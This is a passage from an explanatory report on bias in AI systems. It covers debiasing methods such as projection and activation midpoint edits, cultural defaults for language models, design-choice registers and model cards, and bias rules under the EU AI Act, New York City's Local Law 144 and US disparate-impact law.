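For example, suppose each vector has three numbers, the first of which is the gender direction, and "nurse" is (0.48, 0.80, 0.36). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.80, 0.36), which has length 0.88. Dividing by that length gives (0, 0.91, 0.41). A second step adjusts pairs such as "woman" and "man" so that "nurse" is equally close to both. This step can remove useful distinctions, such as the extra meaning "grandfather" has as a verb, to exempt an existing contract from new rules, which "grandmother" lacks.

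The weakness of this method is that the remaining numbers can still carry gender stereotypes. Suppose the second number reflects how often a word appears near words about care. "Nurse", "nanny" and "receptionist" would still have high values, and "captain" and "boss" low ones, so a classifier could separate the stereotypically female jobs from the male ones without the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg reported this problem in 2019. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) summarise the 2019 finding that such methods remove the gender direction but leave words with similar biases clustered together. The remaining numbers are proxies for gender, like the career break that stayed in the employer's model after the developer deleted gender.

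Chand and colleagues applied the same subtraction, along with two other kinds of correction, to ten modern language models. Reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased another, such as religious bias, or made the models less coherent. A developer who measures only the targeted bias would miss these side effects.

#### An edit that worked on realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks used a gentler version on the hiring task. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer of the network. The researchers found the directions in which activations differed most between women and men and between Black and white people, using a separate set of invented decisions. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

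v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the value of v · u averages 9 for women and 5 for men, so b is 7. Applications with values of 8.6 and 4.9 would both move to 7. Subtracting the whole gender part, as in the 2016 formula, would move both to 0, a value that may never occur in the network's normal use. That may be why full removal left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

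In the four edited open models, the midpoint method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race in a résumé was membership of a college's alumni network. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

This is the strongest evidence for any remedy in this section, because the edit worked under conditions in which instructions failed. But customers can't apply it to GPT-4o or Claude, because only the developers can access those models' activations. The researchers also tested it only in hiring, with two racial groups and two genders. A model that answers medical questions has to take a patient's sex into account, so a developer would have to switch the edit off for that use.

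Later studies give reasons for caution about applying internal edits elsewhere. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), removing selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognize which group a name suggested. But removing features chosen the same way increased bias in tasks about education. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the gender that Llama 2 7B was about to express. After the standard edits, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender 89–99% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Pushing women's and men's activations in opposite directions had probably left a new trace of the original gender.

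Gender can thus remain recoverable even after an edit changes a model's output. The output matters more for a hiring tool, but the remaining information could affect decisions in untested situations, so developers should repeat the hiring tests whenever they change the prompt or the task.

### Which culture a model should follow

Most corrections for gender bias are meant to make a model treat women and men the same. The goal of correcting cultural bias is disputed, because advice that suits a user in Oslo may embarrass one in Osaka. A developer can give everyone the same default, adapt the model to each user's culture, or let users choose.

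The best argument for a single default is that the language a user writes in shouldn't weaken the answer to a question about rights or facts, such as whether a woman may refuse a marriage. A single default is also easier to audit. But no default is free of culture. The OpenAI models tested by Tao and co-authors, for example, leaned towards Western values. Users outside the West have to adjust to those values or explain their own each time.

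Adaptation makes most sense for customs that differ between cultures without one being better, such as how to address a teacher or word a letter of condolence. It can work when the model is given the country, since naming it brought the newer models in the same study closer to local opinion in most cases. Adaptation is harder when the user's background is unknown. *DAIQ* tested 18 models on questions that contained no clue to who was asking. The models often guessed the user's demographic group anyway and fitted their answers to stereotypes about it. Instructing them not to guess reduced this substantially.

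Even a chatbot that guesses users' cultures well will often misjudge what an individual prefers. If it identifies the right country for 80% of users, and 70% of people in each country prefer the usual custom, both conditions hold for only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of users, and the other 44% get suitable advice only by chance.

A developer also has to decide which parts of a culture a model should follow. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, models scored applicants' fit with Japanese workplace culture and rated women higher, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. The researchers see this as a failure to make culturally informed judgments. This standard is doubtful for hiring, because a model that followed Japanese practice more closely might have favoured men.

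Letting users choose which cultural customs the model follows avoids guessing and suits people who differ from their country's average. A migrant may want one set of customs for letters to an employer and another for letters home. But many people never change a setting, so they would still get the company's default. A menu of countries also ignores differences within each country. A sentence in the user's own words, such as "this is for my Korean mother-in-law", gives the model more information.

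The best cultural standard for a model to apply seems to depend on the question. It should use one standard for facts, rights and decisions about other people, since an employer shouldn't be able to select a culture that disfavours women. For manners and personal advice, it can follow what users say about themselves. If they say nothing and the answer depends on their culture, the model can ask or describe two customs, though this makes the conversation longer.

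## Recording the design choices and meeting the law

Investigators found no document explaining why DUO's developers gave the lowest vocational levels a factor of 1.2. A developer can avoid this by recording each choice when making it, before anyone has a reason to defend it.

### A register of choices

A register of design choices has one line per choice, which records what the developers chose, why, which alternative they rejected, which group could be worse off and which test would show it. The rejected alternative is the most useful entry for finding design bias, because a gap between groups is design bias only if another choice would have narrowed it. An auditor who knows the alternative can fit the model both ways and measure how much the gap changes.

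The table shows two sample lines as columns. The first covers a choice in AMAS, the Austrian model for job seekers, and the reason the agency's president gave for it. The second is for an invented developer of a language model. The limits in the last row are also invented.

| | Scoring model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Count care duties only for women | Remove every web page that contains a word on a block list |
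| Reason | Our data show little effect of care duties on men's chances | The list is cheap and removes a lot of pornography |
| Alternative rejected | A separate weight for men with care duties | A classifier that judges the whole page |
| Who could lose | Single fathers, who may get too high a score and too little support | Speakers of African American Language, and people who write about harassment or their own sexuality |
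| Test | Fit the model with the extra weight. Keep it if it lowers men's sums by more than 0.05 | Have native speakers pick out pages in the dialect. Drop the list if it removes these more than 1.5 times as often as other pages |

C4's block list would probably have failed the second test, since it removed documents classified as African American Language more than four times as often as documents overall. The developers have to set the limit before they see the result, because otherwise they can pick a limit that the model passes. The line should also name the person who will run the test, since Rotterdam had a script for checking its fraud model and never used it.

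A register can hold only the choices that developers notice, and nearly everyone who placed the letter H in the puzzle about incomplete instructions made an assumption without mentioning it. The register should therefore have fixed headings for each type of model. For a scoring model, these are the target, the training cases, each variable, any weight set by hand and the threshold. For a language model, they are each language's share of the training text, the tokenizer's sample, the filters, and the raters with their instructions. A developer who kept a default has to write "default" as the reason, so an auditor can see which choices nobody thought about. Specific headings seem more promising than a general reminder about bias, which mainly reduced random errors in the experiment with 400 engineers.

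Recording the variables alone would have taken 315 lines for Rotterdam's model. That is a lot of work, but developers probably shouldn't use a variable if nobody can give a reason for it in one sentence.

### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets and models. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 framework of computer bias, and Emily Bender proposed *data statements* for language datasets in 2018. Timnit Gebru and co-authors proposed *datasheets* for datasets of any kind, and Margaret Mitchell and co-authors proposed *model cards* for models in 2019.

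| | Data statement | Datasheet | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A language dataset | Any dataset | A trained model |
| Main questions | Which variety of a language is it? Who wrote the text, and who labelled it? | Why and how did its makers collect it? What did they remove? What should nobody use it for? | What is the model for? How well does it work for each group? |
| Bias it could expose | Raters from a single country | A filter that removes a dialect | A higher error rate for women |

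The data statement for Dynahate, the hate-speech dataset, shows that most of the raters were young, white and British. A model card for the American hospital model could have looked reassuring by reporting equally accurate cost predictions for Black and white patients, even though the fault was the choice to predict cost. None of the forms systematically covers the alternatives that the developers rejected, so a register adds information even when a team already fills in the forms.

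There is little evidence that any of these forms of documentation changes decisions. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. That is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and engineers who raise an issue may still keep the variable or dataset that caused it.

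Weixin Liang and co-authors (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the limitations and evaluation sections were among the most neglected. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, weekly downloads tended to rise. Documentation may therefore influence which model people pick, but downloads don't show whether they picked a fairer one or whether any developer changed a model after writing its card.

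### Questioning a team about its choices

Developers can also get help from people outside the team. *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers* (Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff, 2025) describes a method in which outsiders question a team about each stage of its project, then draw a map linking the team's decisions and outside constraints to possible biases. The three researchers (an ethicist, an informatics engineer and a sociologist) tried this with the makers of a Chilean language model that finds diseases, body parts, medicines and other items in referrals to public hospitals. Three developers took part in a two-hour interview, and two of them discussed the resulting map in a second session.

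The interview revealed two choices the team had hardly considered. The developers had labelled only diagnoses of more than 100 characters, which excluded dental entries more often because dental diagnoses averaged 28 words and medical ones 42. The team had also aimed for similar numbers of dental and medical examples, partly because it had a dentist available to work on them. Dental referrals made up 12% of the data but 41% of the labelled examples, so a dental referral was about five times as likely as a medical one to be labelled. One developer said of the sampling, "we did not make any conscious decisions about it".

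"We had a dentist" is a weak reason for deciding how much a national health model learns about teeth, although giving a small category a larger share can be sensible, as it is for small languages in a training corpus. If the team had recorded the reason in a register, they would have seen that it was weak while they could still change the share. The developers also said they had cared only about the best F1 score, which measures how many items a model finds and how many of its finds are correct. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call this a professional bias, meaning a habit, acquired in the developers' training, of looking for technical solutions.

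The study shows that questions from outsiders can reveal unexamined choices. It is unknown whether such questions lead to a fairer model, because the team had already built this one and the researchers didn't measure its errors before and after the questioning. The researchers also showed the developers a chart of common biases during the interview, which makes people likely to name some. The choices they uncovered concerned medical specialties, so any effect on women or cultural minorities is a guess.

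### Asking the people affected

The entry on who could lose out is the hardest for developers to fill in alone. People affected by a system's decisions may know things the developers don't, such as that a missed letter looks like fraud in the records.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and co-authors let people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food, shape the scoring itself. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they would choose between recipients, and the algorithm counted each model's choice as a vote on every delivery. The researchers report that the algorithm distributed food more fairly and that the process exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. The study covered a single charity whose managers wanted the help.

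An organisation can also accept advice on a system's details but reject advice on whether to go ahead with it. Amsterdam's developers removed some variables after the Participation Council objected to them, but the city continued the project for another 20 months after the council advised stopping it. The volunteers in Simson and colleagues' study could reject options for a model's design, but nobody asked them whether the model should exist. Any consultation should therefore cover the system's purpose and take place before the developers have spent most of the budget.

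### The EU AI Act

European law will soon require part of such a register. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the AI Act's rules on data as amended to 27 July 2026. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A provider, the company or authority that develops such a system, has to manage its training and test data with attention to

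- the relevant design choices (paragraph 2a)
- assumptions, especially about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" (2d)
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination (2f)
- suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases (2g).

The data must also be representative enough of the people concerned and reflect the place and setting where the system will operate.

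None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses named above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. Developers therefore have no official standard for how much bias they must remove.

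Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, at which point all the duties apply. This gives companies a reason to leave a biased model alone, since replacing a bad target would ordinarily count as a significant change. However, the act as adopted in 2024 sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use to comply.

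#### What the documentation must contain

The provider must also write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, its accuracy for specific groups and the tests for discriminatory effects. These items cover most of a register's columns. *Annex IV* doesn't explicitly require rejected alternatives, although the provider must explain any trade-offs made to comply with the act. The documentation goes to authorities and official assessors, so a rejected job applicant can't simply look it up.

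Paragraph 2d is aimed at the kind of assumption that went wrong in the American hospital model. The hospital model's developers would have had to write that they were using cost to represent medical need. Rotterdam's developers would have had to write that they were treating a recorded violation as fraud, although their label included honest mistakes. An inspector would then know which assumptions to test, though a provider could still record a bad assumption and keep using it.

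DUO's score would probably fall outside the act, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Even when the act does cover a system that hasn't learned from data, Article 10 applies only to the system's test data. The law therefore offers the least protection where developers set the weights by intuition.

It is also hard to detect that a filter has removed a dialect from a language model's corpus. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool, but it didn't choose the corpus. The act requires a written agreement in which the supplier sets out the information the company needs to comply. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to document filtering and any methods for detecting bias, and to show this documentation to the authorities on request. An official could find the block list in that documentation,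 but someone would still have to run the test in the register to learn whom the list affected.

#### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. A new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 regulation extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, including language models. It doesn't oblige them to look for bias. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an independent auditor.

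### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and it must publish a summary. The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

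*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

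Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 30 applicants left the gender question blank. Ten were men, of whom 5 advanced, and 20 were women, of whom 2 advanced. The true rates are then 55 / 110 = 0.50 for men and 42 / 120 = 0.35 for women, and the ratio is 0.70 instead of 0.80. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants with missing data, they found that many audited tools could break the four-fifths rule.

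If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do. The published ratio of the women's share to the men's would be 1, showing no gap. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

#### Choices the ratio can't reveal

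A ratio of selection rates can suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In the hospital study, Black patients made up about 12.3% of all patients and 17.7% of those the model selected automatically. The model therefore selected Black patients at 17.7 / 12.3 = 1.44 times the average rate and white patients at 82.3 / 87.7 = 0.94 times. The impact ratio for white patients would be 0.94 / 1.44 = 0.65, which suggests discrimination against them, even though Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The ratio doesn't account for need, so it can't reveal a badly chosen target.

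The audits also don't cover most cultural bias. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that marks down applicants for their dialect might lower the ratio for Black applicants, but the audit would not identify dialect as the cause. If the tool marked down white speakers of a regional dialect, the average for all white applicants would hide the effect.

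#### Compliance

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output overrides other conclusions or is the sole or most important factor in a decision, and that employers judge this for themselves. An employer that says its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview can skip the audit. The published results are likely to look better than typical ones, because an employer that gets a bad ratio can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply.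 The finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that hiring tools treat groups alike.

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has since become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), but it is too early to say whether more employers will publish audits as a result.

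### Federal and state law in the United States

American employment law has long recognized *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it excludes one group more than another, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employer has to show that such a practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.

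The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII. But they rarely know how a tool treated other applicants, and a federal agency could have demanded those records for them.

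Disparate-impact law can address design choices that New York's audit can't, because a court may consider whether a different target or variable would have worked as well with less disparate impact. The law covers race, sex and national origin, among other characteristics. Dialect isn't itself protected, so a speaker of African American English would have to show that the tool rejected more Black applicants.

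States have filled some of the gap. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) finds that American legislators have proposed many AI laws but passed few, most of them narrow. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also allow evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, to count in a discrimination case. A register showing completed tests would be useful evidence in such a case, but one that lists a known risk without a test could hurt the employer. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing attention from the state's regulators.

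Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The postcode ban is easy to check because, unusually, it names a variable. However, an employer could replace the postcode with the distance to the office, much as DUO used the distance to the parents' address. Only the broader ban would then apply, and checking compliance with it requires measuring the AI's effect.
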